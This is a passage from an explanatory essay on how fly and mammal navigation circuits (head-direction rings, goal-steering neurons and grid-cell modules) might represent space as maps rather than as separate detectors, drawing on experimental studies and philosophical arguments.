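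Kim and colleagues contrast this with a winner-take-all network, in which every cell has the same connection to every other cell. One cell can still win and stay active, but no cell is closer to the winner than any other, so if noise dislodges the activity, it can jump to any other cell.

### One bump in the fly's brain

The fly's compass neurons receive signals in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain, where each neuron occupies one wedge. Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), held a fly's head still and let it walk on a floating ball inside a cylinder of LEDs. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on the LEDs turned as real surroundings would. Each fly carried a protein that glows in active neurons, so the experimenters could watch all the wedges at once.

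In 15 flies, a single bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned relative to a bright stripe. A scene with several features produced a bump of almost the same width, about 85 degrees compared with 82 for the stripe, so the neurons were not just responding to whatever was in view. Two identical stripes on opposite sides still produced only one bump. The same heading could put the bump at the top of the doughnut in one fly and at the bottom in another.

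The bump also followed the fly's turns in complete darkness, although errors built up over time. When a fly stood still in the dark, the ring sometimes kept the fly's heading for more than 30 seconds. The glow could fade, but the bump reappeared in the expected place when the fly moved again.

Persistence alone doesn't require a map, since a capacitor keeps the siren going in Facchin's imaginary smoke alarm. It matters more that the bump moved to the correct wedge when a fly turned in the dark, with no outside cue to indicate that wedge. The fly's own movements indicated only how far it had turned, so the brain had to combine the size of the turn with the bump's old position.

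Kim and colleagues tested whether the compass neurons themselves hold the bump in place. They used a laser to activate one part of the ring in tethered, flying flies. A new bump formed there, and the old one faded. After about a second, with the flies in darkness, they switched the laser off. The artificial bump shrank to a natural size, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to nearby wedges. A winner-take-all network would have produced jumps to distant wedges.

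When they stimulated two places at once, they could always suppress one bump by making the light on the other strong enough. They also found that it took about as much laser power to make the bump jump 90 degrees as 180. This fits a ring with narrow excitation and uniform inhibition better than one whose connections follow a broad cosine.

### The neurons that push the bump

The ellipsoid body exchanges signals with the protocerebral bridge, a row of 18 compartments that runs across the fly's brain. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green, Adachi and colleagues, 2017) describes an offset in this wiring. Compass neurons connect each section of the ring to matching compartments in the left and right halves of the bridge. A second group, the shifting neurons, carries activity back to the ring, landing one section further clockwise from the left half of the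 bridge and one section further anticlockwise from the right half.

Suppose the bump is at section 5. It excites the shifting neurons in compartment 5 on both sides, and while the fly walks straight, their effects balance. When the fly turns right, the shifting neurons in the right half fire more. They excite section 4, so the bump moves there. The bump then excites the shifting neurons in compartment 4, and the process repeats until the turn ends.

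Green and colleagues found that the imbalance between the two halves grew with the fly's turning speed, as this mechanism requires. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports the same kind of signal in single shifting neurons and presents a model of the circuit that reproduced most of the activity.

Green and colleagues then gave the shifting neurons a protein that impairs their output when they are warm. At 32 °C, the bump no longer followed the fly's turns reliably in the dark. In one fly, the correlation between the bump's speed and the fly's turning speed fell from 0.78 to 0.36. Warming a control fly lowered it only from 0.75 to 0.64. When the flies with impaired neurons could see a bright bar, their bumps showed no consistent impairment.

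This is close to an intervention test. The treatment disturbs the match between steps round the ring and turns of the body, but leaves each compass neuron's link to the visible bar intact. The bump tracks the fly less well only when there is no bar to correct it, just as Shea's toy car depended on its card only when it had no sensor. The experiment falls short of an intervention test because the treatment weakened the connections instead of matching them to the wrong turns, and because the experimenters measured how well the bump tracked the fly, not how well the fly found its way.

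Activating the shifting neurons had the opposite effect. When Green and colleagues released a chemical onto one or two compartments, the bump appeared one step to the side of the stimulated neurons, as expected from the anatomy.

### Attaching the ring to a scene

Visual signals reach the compass neurons through cells called ring neurons. Each ring neuron responds to one part of the visual field, but its fibre runs past every compass neuron. The anatomy therefore doesn't determine which view goes with which position of the bump.

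Fisher, Lu and colleagues, in *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network* (2019), recorded 73 compass neurons in 68 flies while flashing a bar at random positions. Almost every neuron was inhibited by the bar at some positions but not others, and the pattern differed between flies. In another experiment, 19 flies walked in a scene with one bar, then for 20 minutes with two identical bars on opposite sides, then with one bar again. The two-bar scene looks the same after half a turn, so the bump switched between two alignments. In about half the flies, it kept switching for several minutes after the second bar was removed, or settled into a new alignment.

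Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, chose the new alignment themselves. They used a laser to move the bump through eight positions on the ring and turned the scene with it, keeping the same angle between the two. After five minutes, they turned off the laser and gave the fly control of the scene again, and the bump kept the imposed alignment.

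They also trained some flies on only part of the ring. When the bump had covered half the ring during training, 6 of 10 flies later used the new alignment around the whole ring. When it had covered only 60 degrees, 7 of 20 did. If the neurons were separate detectors, the new alignment would have applied only to the trained directions. In the ring, the fly's turning signals can move the bump into the untrained part at the correct angle, and the neurons there can then form their own links with the scene.

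The 60-degree result is less striking than it sounds, because the bump is about 90 degrees wide and a fly can see almost 320 degrees of its surroundings without turning. The training therefore reached more neurons and more of the scene than the bump's range suggests, and most of the flies still failed. But the successes are the closest match so far to Shea's thought experiment, in which a cell comes to represent a place through its links with other cells. Before any view is linked to them, the neurons in the untrained part of the ring have a heading only because of their position on it.

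Vertebrates may attach scenes to headings in a similar way. Tanaka and Portugues found that head-direction cells in larval zebrafish can track several scenes, and that the alignment between landmarks and cells varies from fish to fish and depends on experience. According to *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish* (2023), the fish's heading signal keeps working without input from sight or the sense of balance. It probably relies on copies of the commands that make the fish swim.

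### Head-direction cells in mammals

The fly's compass neurons form a ring in the tissue, with neighbouring neurons tuned to neighbouring headings. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* points out that mammals have no such ring and their head-direction cells are spread over several brain regions. As with orientation columns, this physical layout therefore seems dispensable. Nobody has yet been able to measure the connections among the mammalian cells, so the evidence that they form a ring attractor comes mostly from how they behave together.

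When the landmarks change, the cells' preferred directions change together. In *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex*, experimenters replaced all the visual cues around the mice. Across 12 recordings from four mice, the preferred directions of most heading cells shifted by the same angle within each recording. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022) rotated rats until the cells lost their preferred directions, though they kept firing. The preferred directions stayed stable when the rats could see landmarks.

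Cells that receive the same visual signals might shift together even without connections between them. Sleep is a better test, because the head is still and the eyes provide no landmarks. Peyrache and colleagues (2015) found that head-direction cells that fired together when mice were awake also fired together during sleep, and cells that preferred opposite directions still fired at different times.

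The same holds for the whole population. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) found that the population states of these cells form a ring in activity space, both when mice are awake and during REM sleep. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports the same shape, one curve with one hole, from an analysis that did not use the direction the mice were facing.

Activity also seems to move meaningfully round the ring during REM sleep. In *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements* (2022), researchers recorded 30 to 72 head-direction cells in each of six mice. When an awake mouse turns its head, its eyes jump in the same direction. During REM sleep, the head didn't turn, but the eyes still jumped in the direction the decoded heading was changing.

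Control from inside the system, the second of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's marks of a map, therefore applies to head-direction cells as well as to place cells. If a cell's only function were to signal where the head is pointing, its signal would be wrong for most of the night. Some direction-tuned cells also depart from the actual heading during waking. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025) describes an internal direction signal that swings between left and right several times a second, including during REM sleep.

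A single ring doesn't account for everything these cells do. *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation* (2023) notes that much of the variation in their activity during sleep doesn't lie along one circle. When the researchers rotated a landmark in view of waking mice, they found that the population's overall level of activity also varied, and that this level helped predict how quickly the cells would realign with the landmark.

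The cells in these recordings might also be copying a ring elsewhere in the brain. Song and Wang cite evidence in *Angular Path Integration by Moving "Hill of Activity"* (2005) that the signal in rodents starts deeper in the brain, in a loop between two small regions. Their model produces a stable, movable bump without any excitation between head-direction cells. This is possible because excitation in the invented network of eight cells only cancels nearby inhibition, so a network whose cells don't inhibit their neighbours would behave exactly the same way. In either case, the connections have to match the angles between preferred directions.

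A 2026 review, *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, still says only that the way these populations drift, jump and realign may reflect continuous attractor dynamics. The case is much stronger for flies, whose wiring is known.

### Adding directions together

One of the circuits that read the bump computes the fly's direction of travel, which can differ from its heading when the fly walks sideways or the wind blows it off course.

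In 2022, Lyu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues independently described how the fly does this. Several groups of neurons each receive a copy of the heading bump, rotated by a fixed angle. One copy points 45 degrees to the left of the heading, another points 45 degrees to the right, and two more point diagonally backwards. The strength of each copy depends on how fast the fly is moving along the diagonal it points along. Another group of neurons adds the copies.

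This adds vectors because each copy is roughly a cosine wave across the neurons, and *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study of the complete wiring of this part of the brain, explains how such waves can stand for arrows. The height of the wave is the length of the arrow, and the position of its peak is the arrow's direction. If x is a neuron's position on the ring,

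A cos(x − a) + B cos(x − b) = C cos(x − c)

where C and c are the length and direction of the arrow you get by joining an arrow of length A and direction a to one of length B and direction b.

Suppose a fly faces 0 degrees but moves at speed 1 in a direction 30 degrees to its left. Its speed along the left diagonal is cos 15°, or 0.97, and along the right diagonal cos 75°, or 0.26. The backward copies are silent. Adding an arrow of length 0.97 at 45 degrees to one of length 0.26 at −45 degrees gives an arrow of length 1 at 30 degrees, which matches the fly's actual speed and direction. If the fly faced 100 degrees instead, every copy would rotate by 100 degrees and the summed arrow would point to 130 degrees.

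The circuit works at every heading because a step round the ring always corresponds to the same turn. But each output neuron only adds up its inputs, as the vector sum did in the example with eight cells and three readers. A defender of the detector view could again describe the circuit as a list of separate links, one for each pair of neurons, though steering is harder to describe that way.

### Turning towards a goal

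A fly often walks in one direction for metres. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* describes experiments by Jonathan Green, Vikram Vijayan and Peter Mussells Pires that tested whether the fly is keeping to an internal goal or walking straight by chance. If a fly has a goal direction, its brain must compare that direction with its heading to decide which way to turn.

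In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found neurons whose activity correlates with the fly's goal direction. When they activated some of these neurons with light, flies headed in a direction they had chosen. The goal neurons and the compass neurons both connect to steering neurons, some of which turn the fly left and others right.

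According to the study of the fly's wiring, the two sides receive copies of the heading shifted in opposite directions, each by two columns, or about 90 degrees. The left-turning neurons receive the heading the fly would have if it turned 90 degrees to the left, and the right-turning neurons receive the heading for the same turn to the right. Whichever copy is closer to the goal produces more activity, and the fly turns that way.

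A simple model makes the comparison exact. Each steering neuron adds its heading input to its goal input and squares the total. If both inputs are cosine waves of height 1, the average activity of a group is

1 + cos(angle between the shifted heading and the goal)

A third group of neurons receives a copy shifted by 180 degrees, so it is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. The model gives these values:

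| Goal relative to heading | Left-turning group | Right-turning group | Left minus right | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° to the left | 1.71 | 0.29 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 90° to the left | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 135° to the left | 1.71 | 0.29 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The difference between the left and right groups is twice the sine of the angle from heading to goal, so the turn is the same for a heading of 30 degrees and a goal of 75 as for a heading of 120 and a goal of 165.

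The sine's weakness is that it falls to zero when the fly is facing exactly the wrong way. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that the third group compensates by strengthening the turn when the fly is far off course. They estimated that the three copies are about 120 degrees apart, which would put the left and right copies 60 degrees from the heading instead of 90. In the simple model, this makes the difference between the two sides about 13% smaller at every angle but doesn't change which way the fly turns.

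This circuit uses a relation between two population states. The offset between the heading pattern and the goal pattern represents the angle between those two directions in the world, and that angle determines the turn. Facchin objects that the states of a population never coexist, but that objection doesn't apply here because the two patterns occur at the same time in different neurons.

Adding up a separate contribution from each neuron could not produce the same steering. Suppose that each heading neuron and each goal neuron added a fixed amount to a total, and that the fly turned left if the total was positive and right if it was negative. The fly should turn left with a heading of 0 degrees and a goal of 90, and also with a heading of 180 and a goal of 270, so the totals for these two cases must add up to a positive number. If we swap the goals, the fly should turn right both times,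 so the two totals must add up to a negative number. But both sums contain the same amounts, from the same two headings and two goals, so no choice of amounts can satisfy both conditions. The steering neurons therefore have to do something more than add, such as squaring.

Experiments that move the bump support this account of steering. Kim and colleagues noticed in 2017 that flies tended to turn after the laser shifted their bump. The flies turned significantly more in 47 trials with 10 flies than in 98 control periods. After Green and colleagues stimulated the shifting neurons, flies occasionally turned in the direction that would bring the bump back.

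*Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) followed this up. The experimenters made the bump jump while the fly was walking steadily. The fly was still facing the same way, but its heading pattern no longer matched its goal. If the bump jumped clockwise, the fly typically turned right, which moves the bump anticlockwise. In 40% of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it had started.

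### Whether each cell still signals one heading

Defenders of the detector view can accept all these findings and still say that each compass neuron signals one heading, each goal neuron signals one goal, and the connections merely pass these signals on. Even the steering neurons look like detectors, since Mussells Pires and colleagues found that the firing of single steering neurons depends on a combination of heading and goal. With eight headings and eight goals, 64 detectors could cover every combination, and each could promote a left or right turn.

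The first part of this reply works best when a landmark is in view. Some of Seelig and Jayaraman's flies walked in the dark without having seen any scene while on the ball. Their bumps tracked their turns, but no compass neuron was linked to any particular direction in the room. At most, a neuron could signal that the fly was facing, say, 90 degrees to the left of the direction it had started in. Even that signal depended on the neuron's place in the ring and on the bump having moved the right number of steps.

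The alignment between neurons and directions also varies between flies, so a neuron that fires when one fly faces a landmark may fire when another faces away from it. The same steering circuit can work in every fly if it uses the offset between heading and goal, because the alignment affects both patterns equally and cancels out. If the circuit instead relied on what each neuron signals, every fly would have to learn its own set of turns.

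The list of 64 combinations of heading and goal is accurate but doesn't explain why its entries are correct. Adding 45 degrees to both the heading and the goal never changes the turn, because the shift is nearly the same for every steering neuron on one side of the fly. If there were only a list, this would be a coincidence repeated 64 times. The fly can therefore steer towards a goal it has never had, from a heading it has never combined with that goal.

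The compass neurons' own connections keep activity in one bump of neighbouring neurons and move the bump from each neuron to the next, whether or not the steering neurons respond to it. So the order of the compass neurons doesn't depend on how the steering neurons connect to them, although the alignment between heading neurons and goal neurons partly does. This answers an objection someone might raise, following Shea, that the order exists only in the wiring of the neurons that read it, as it did for the vector sum.

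Like the stimulation of place cells, the experiments in which the bump jumps are not intervention tests, because they make compass neurons fire at headings they don't normally stand for. Two kinds of training that Kim and colleagues devised in 2019 offer a better comparison. One shifted the alignment between scene and ring, and the other inverted it, so that the scene drove the bump round the ring in the opposite direction from normal. Both give almost every neuron a new heading, and each neuron still has only one. But the inversion also reverses the relation between steps on the ring and turns of the body, which the shift preserves.

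Suppose a fly adopts a goal of 75 degrees after its lesson and is now facing 30, so it should turn left. If the lesson shifted everything by 90 degrees, the patterns on the ring are those for 165 and 120. The goal is still 45 degrees to the left, and the fly correctly turns left. If the lesson inverted the ring, the patterns are those for 285 and 330. The goal now appears to be 45 degrees to the right, so the fly turns away from it and should end up facing the opposite direction. If flies instead learned a separate turn for each neuron, the shifted and inverted groups would have about the same amount to relearn and should do equally badly at first.

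Kim and colleagues measured only the bump, so nobody knows how well their flies would have steered. Experimenters would also have to test steering soon after the inversion, because in a simulation of the circuit, the fly's own turning signals eventually undid it.

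## Grid modules: whether location is read from relations between populations

A single ring of cells can cover every heading, because an animal that keeps turning eventually faces the way it started. But an animal that keeps walking in a straight line only gets further away, so one ring can't give every place its own pattern of activity. Mammals nevertheless have many cells whose responses repeat across locations, and a leading theory is that the brain tells places apart by combining several populations of these cells.

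### Grid cells and modules

Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex. When a rat runs around an open box, each grid cell fires in many patches of the floor, and the patches form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The cell's spacing is the distance between neighbouring patches. Two cells with the same spacing and orientation can still differ in phase, meaning that one lattice is a shifted copy of the other.

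Stensola and colleagues (2012) recorded up to 186 grid cells in individual rats and reported in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* that the cells fall into a small number of groups, or modules, which overlap in the tissue. Cells in one module have nearly the same spacing and orientation and differ in phase, while spacing jumps from one module to the next. *From grid cells to place cells with realistic field sizes* takes average spacings of 38.8, 48.4, 65 and 98.4 centimetres from these data.

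The cells of one module together cover the whole floor, so some are active wherever the rat is. But if the rat moves by one spacing along the lattice, the same cells become active again. One module therefore gives the rat's position within a repeat of the lattice, but not which repeat the rat is in. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* qualifies this slightly, because small differences in spacing and orientation between cells in a module add some information about which repeat it is.

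### Position as a set of remainders

Suppose an animal walks along a corridor marked out in steps, and has three modules whose activity repeats every 3, 4 and 5 steps. A module's phase is the remainder after dividing the animal's position by the module's period. Each module has one cell per phase, which makes 12 cells. At step 37, the phases are 1, 1 and 2.

Each phase alone fits many steps. The last one, for example, fits steps 2, 7, 12 and so on. But the three together fit step 37 and no other until step 97. This follows from the Chinese remainder theorem, which *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* applies to grid modules. If no two periods have a common factor greater than 1, each combination of phases occurs only once in a range equal to the product of the periods, here 60 steps. A fourth module with a period of 7 would extend the range to 420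 steps with only seven more cells.

If the phases are a, b and c, the position is the remainder after dividing

40a + 45b + 36c

by 60. The multiplier 40 works for the first module because it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and none when divided by 4 or 5. The other two multipliers do the same for their own modules. For step 37, the sum is 157, which leaves 37.

The arithmetic is very sensitive to errors in a single module:

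| Phases read | Position | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 (correct) | 37 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 17 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 22 | 15 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 13 | 24 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 38 | 1 |

Misreading the last phase as 3 instead of 2 shifts the animal's estimated location by 24 steps, while reading all three phases one too high shifts it by only one step.

The table also shows that similar population states need not stand for nearby places. The states for steps 37 and 13 differ in one module, while those for steps 37 and 38 differ in all three. Churchland's proposal that closeness in activity space stands for similarity in the world therefore fails for this population as a whole. The useful correspondence is within each module, where advancing one phase always matches advancing one step.

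That correspondence makes it possible to calculate the way to a goal. Suppose the animal is at step 37 and its food is at step 44, where the phases are 2, 0 and 4. Subtracting the current phases module by module gives 1, −1 and 2. In a module with a period of 4, −1 is the same as 3, so the differences are 1, 3 and 2. This is the combination for 7, so the food is seven steps ahead. Any two places seven steps apart give the same three differences. The return journey gives 53, which means seven steps back because it is seven short of 60.

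### Two ways of reading several modules

Fiete and colleagues (2008) proposed that grid modules work roughly like these remainders. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023) call this a modulo code in *Are grid cells used for navigation?* and contrast it with a closely related nested code, which Stemmler and colleagues (2015) developed.

A nested code can be read from coarse to fine. Suppose the periods are 60, 12 and 3 steps, and the largest module puts the animal near step 35. The middle module has a phase of 1, which fits steps 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49. Of these, 37 is closest to 35. The smallest module then corrects any slight error that remains. Misreading the largest module by five steps doesn't change the final estimate, but misreading the smallest by one step shifts it by one step. The drawback is that the range can't exceed the largest period, whereas the periods of 3, 4 and 5 covered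 a range 12 times their largest period.

The known spacings don't show which reading is right. According to *An efficient coding theory for a dynamic trajectory predicts non-uniform allocation*, researchers have measured only the three or four smallest modules in rodents, and each spacing is about 1.4 times the one before. If that ratio continued, the tenth module would have a spacing of about 8 metres. Under the theory, a rat with 100,000 grid cells could have at most 16 modules if each had half as many cells as the one before, and the sixteenth would have a spacing of about 60 metres.

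The modulo code may also be less fragile than the example suggests, since real modules contain many cells. Towse, Barry and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal configurations of spatial scale for grid cell firing under noise*, simulated noisy grid cells and distinguished small errors in the decoded location from large errors caused by decoding to the wrong repeat of the grid pattern. Large errors were rare with eight modules of 100 cells each.

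A set of detectors could read either code. A place cell for step 37 could take input from one cell in each of the three modules and fire only when all three were active. Sixty such place cells would cover the range, and an animal could learn each cell's inputs separately. If someone swapped two phases in one module, the animal could recover by learning new inputs.

Finding the way to a goal is harder with a list, which would need a separate entry for every pair of places, or 3,600 entries. Subtracting phases within each module requires only 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 entries, plus a way to combine the three results, and it works for pairs of places that the animal has never associated. So evidence that the brain subtracts phases would support the map view in a way that evidence of accurate place cells does not.

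### One module as a doughnut

The relations between grid cells in a module are stable. Yoon and colleagues (2013) found that grid cells in the same module keep their phase relations when an animal moves to a different environment. Whether two cells fire in the same patches or different ones in one room, they do the same in the next. Other researchers found the same during sleep. Almog, Tocker and colleagues (2019), in *During hippocampal inactivation, grid cells maintain their synchrony*, showed that cells continue to fire together even when silencing the hippocampus has destroyed their grid pattern. In mice running in virtual reality, *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* identified 15,342 grid cells among 68,484 neurons, and cells in the same module kept their phase relations over long distances.

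A continuous attractor would explain this stability, as it does for head-direction cells. In a grid module, the bump of activity should move on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One repeating unit of the lattice is a rhombus. When a rat leaves it through one side, the module's activity is the same as if the rat had entered through the opposite side. Joining each pair of opposite sides turns the rhombus into a torus.

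Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus in the activity of grid cells from three rats. They recorded 7,671 neurons and identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each. They reduced each module's activity to six dimensions, treated each population state as a point, and expanded a ball around each point. As the balls merge, holes appear and later fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes reflect the shape of the data, while brief ones may be noise. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one cavity. All six modules had these features while the rats explored an open box, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

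Any set of cells with the same lattice and a full range of phases will pass through states that form a torus as a rat crosses the floor, even if no cell influences another, so a torus during waking isn't evidence on its own that the cells are connected. Sleep is a better test, as it was for head-direction cells. Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Where the torus appeared, cells kept their places on it. The average distance between a cell's location on the waking torus and on the REM torus was 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees when the cells were shuffled.

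Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that rhythms in the cells' firing play a key role in whether the torus appears, so its presence or absence may not depend on the wiring alone. But the evidence from stable relations between pairs of cells doesn't depend on detecting a torus, and it supports the same conclusion as the torus does.

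### Whether animals need the relations within a module

An attractor uses its own connections whenever it moves the bump. The obvious task for testing whether this matters to an animal's success is path integration, in which the animal tracks its position from its own movements, without landmarks.

In *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, Gill, Ancau and colleagues (2017) removed a type of receptor from the part of the mouse brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells and made the mice worse at path integration, but did not affect the other spatial cells examined in that region and the hippocampus.

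Other ways of disrupting grid cells are less selective. *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity in a mouse model* describes how silencing one region also disturbs signals about running speed, and silencing another disturbs head-direction tuning. *Stellate Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Are Required for Spatial Learning* (2018) reports impaired learning after inactivation of a cell type that isn't defined by grid firing.

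Disease models have a similar problem. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* tested mice with a condition that resembles early Alzheimer's disease and impairs their grid cells. The mice had to find food in the dark and return to a refuge. Adult mice with the condition reached the refuge at their first contact with the wall 29% of the time, compared with 57% for healthy adults. But the condition may affect much else in the brain, and the mice that did this task were not the ones whose cells the researchers recorded.

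Gill and colleagues' experiment is therefore the best evidence that path integration depends on grid cells, but it isn't an intervention test. Removing the receptors disrupted each cell's link to places on the floor. It may or may not have disrupted the relations between cells, which Almog and colleagues showed can survive the loss of the grid pattern.

Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the two in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*. They recorded 931 grid cells in 17 mice. Each mouse left a home base, searched an arena for a lever, pressed it and went home for food. The lever's location changed every few trials, and on many trials the arena was completely dark. The mice made larger errors in the dark but still headed home more accurately than chance.

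During this task, the cells no longer had a stable grid pattern on the arena floor. On the way home in the dark, where a cell fired depended mainly on the mouse's distance from the lever, as if the grid had shifted to a new starting point. Yet cells that tended to fire together during ordinary exploration still did so, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two conditions across 1,863 pairs. The grid's orientation also drifted during a trial, and the drift predicted the direction in which the mouse tried to go home.

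This is a problem for the view that each grid cell contributes by signalling fixed places on the floor, because the places where the cells fired changed within a trial while the relations among the cells did not. A downstream circuit could still follow the mouse's movement from the changes in phase since it left the lever. But the result is a correlation, and an error in the head-direction system could rotate the grid and separately send the mouse the wrong way, even if no circuit read the grid.

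Stable relations between grid cells are also not enough for successful navigation if their firing isn't anchored to the environment. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, trained mice to remember a location on a virtual track. Sometimes the grid cells' firing stayed aligned with the track, and sometimes it followed only the distance the mouse had run. The mice did better at path integration when the firing was aligned with the track. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* likewise found that the torus stayed intact in mice on a running wheel while its alignment with a virtual track shifted.

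The relations within a module are therefore real, stable and very probably part of how the brain updates its estimate of position. They plausibly improve navigation, but this is unproven. A direct test would alter the connections so that each step moved the bump of activity by the wrong amount, while still letting landmarks correct each cell's firing in the light. If the relations do help the animal navigate, it should get lost only in the dark.

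### Modules that drift together

Unlike cells in the same module, two cells in different modules have no fixed firing relation, since they may fire together in one part of a room and separately in another. If the brain combines modules to estimate location, it must still keep them coordinated, because a small error in one can shift the estimate a long way.

In *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated*, Waaga, Agmon and colleagues (2022) tested whether position estimates from different grid modules stay aligned. They recorded 842 grid cells in four rats over five sessions, with two or three modules in each. The rats searched for food in a round arena 1.5 metres across, first in darkness for nearly an hour and then with the lights on. The experimenters estimated the rat's position from all the modules together and from each one separately, then measured how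 far apart the estimates were.

In the dark, the combined estimate was often tens of centimetres from the rat's actual position, but the modules still agreed to within a few centimetres. In one session, the combined estimate was wrong by about 30 centimetres during the worst periods and about 5 during the best, and the modules agreed equally well in both. When the experimenters artificially shifted the modules by different amounts, the disagreement rose sharply, so their method could have detected independent drift.

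A faulty signal about the rat's speed or direction would push every module the same way, which might account for much of the shared drift. But small, separate errors should still build up in each module over an hour. Waaga and colleagues conclude that something in the brain corrects these errors, perhaps connections between modules or signals returning from the hippocampus. Such a mechanism would make sense if other cells read the modules together, but its existence doesn't show how those cells read them.

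The modules seem to be more independent of one another between environments. Stensola and colleagues found that modules can respond independently when a room changes shape. *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping* (Lykken, Kanter and colleagues, 2025) connects this independence with remapping, in which place cells take on an entirely new arrangement when an animal enters a different room.

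The corridor example shows why independence would have this effect. Suppose a room is ten steps long and uses the phase combinations for steps 0 to 9. In a second room of the same length, only the module with a period of 3 has shifted, by one phase. The second room uses the combinations for steps 40 to 49, so it activates ten place cells that were not active in the first. If all three modules had shifted by one phase, the second room would use the combinations for steps 1 to 10. Nine of the first room's place cells would fire again, each one step from where it fired before.

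Place cells can also remap when the strength of their grid input changes, rather than its phase. In *Reproducible and predictable reorganization of place fields*, Lykken, Kanter and colleagues (2026) used a drug to activate certain entorhinal cells in mice. Earlier work had shown that this changes how strongly a grid cell fires in each of its patches, makes place cells remap and impairs spatial memory. Repeating the treatment on consecutive days changed the place cells in similar ways each time. Remapping alone therefore doesn't show that modules have shifted relative to one another.

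Even if place cells respond to the alignment of modules, the modules need not be a map. The case resembles Shea's example of the two eyes, because the combination of phases 1, 1 and 2 stands for one location, not a relation between locations. A place cell that fires for that combination can be a detector with three inputs. There is good evidence that modules stay coordinated and that place cells respond to their combined activity, but no comparable evidence that the brain uses relations between modules to represent relations between places.

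### Finding a straight route

Vector navigation would provide that evidence. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, by Bush and colleagues (2015), explains that mammals can head straight for a remembered goal through places they have never visited. They can sometimes do so after a single trial, which leaves no time to learn a separate response for each starting point. Bush and colleagues consider how networks could calculate the direct route from grid cell activity.

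*Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* presents one such model. One population of grid cells represents where the animal is, another represents its destination, and a decoder calculates the direction and distance between them. The destination can be an intermediate point, so the animal can steer around an obstacle. As in the fly's steering circuit, the two patterns exist at the same time in different cells. Experimenters have identified the fly's goal neurons, but the second grid population is an assumption of the model.

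Grid cells can represent places other than the animal's current location. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* describes how, several times a second, the location represented by grid cells and place cells moves outward from the rat's position in a straight line, to the left on one theta cycle and to the right on the next. These sweeps can extend into places the rat has never visited. Signals from those places could not be driving the cells, so their firing order must come from relations within the network. This is good evidence for the second of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's marks.

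Alternating sweeps are weaker evidence of planning, even though place cells also sweep alternately down the two arms of a T-shaped maze, as if the animal were considering its options. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* explains this more simply with a simulation in which the entorhinal sweeps alternate between left and right regardless of the maze's shape. The simulated place cells have fields only on or near the maze, so their activity seems to run down one arm and then the other. Recordings from an M-shaped maze fit this explanation, since the entorhinal sweeps alternated in the central stem and at the corners as well as where the rat had a choice. The alternation is therefore not a sign that an animal is comparing routes, though the sweeps could still help it learn about its surroundings.

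### Distorted grids

All these calculations assume that a step in phase matches the same distance everywhere. Ginosar and colleagues argue that this holds only in the small, empty, symmetrical boxes of most experiments. In a trapezoid, the lattice bends in the narrow part. In a maze of separate compartments, it breaks into local patterns, which are similar in compartments that look alike. Patches of firing can move towards food or shelter. When rats climbed a vertical wall, more than 60% of the cells with a clear grid on the floor lost it. In bats flying through a room, the distances between neighbouring patches stayed roughly constant but the angles did not, so there was no lattice.

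Ginosar and colleagues conclude that grid cells are unlikely to guide long journeys. They suggest that the cells may instead measure distances near a landmark, measure space as it matters to the animal, or mark important places through the distortions. If the first suggestion is right, animals would still use relations within a module, but only over short distances, and they would have little use for the enormous range of the modulo code.

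Gardner and colleagues offer a partial reply. They also tested their rats on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the grid patterns but left the torus intact. They infer that the distortion is in how the floor maps onto the torus, not in the torus itself. Ginosar and colleagues respond that the track was symmetrical, that the rats could see all of it and that the distortions were mild. The reply also leaves the problem for navigation unsolved, because subtracting phases gives the right distance only if the floor maps onto the torus evenly.

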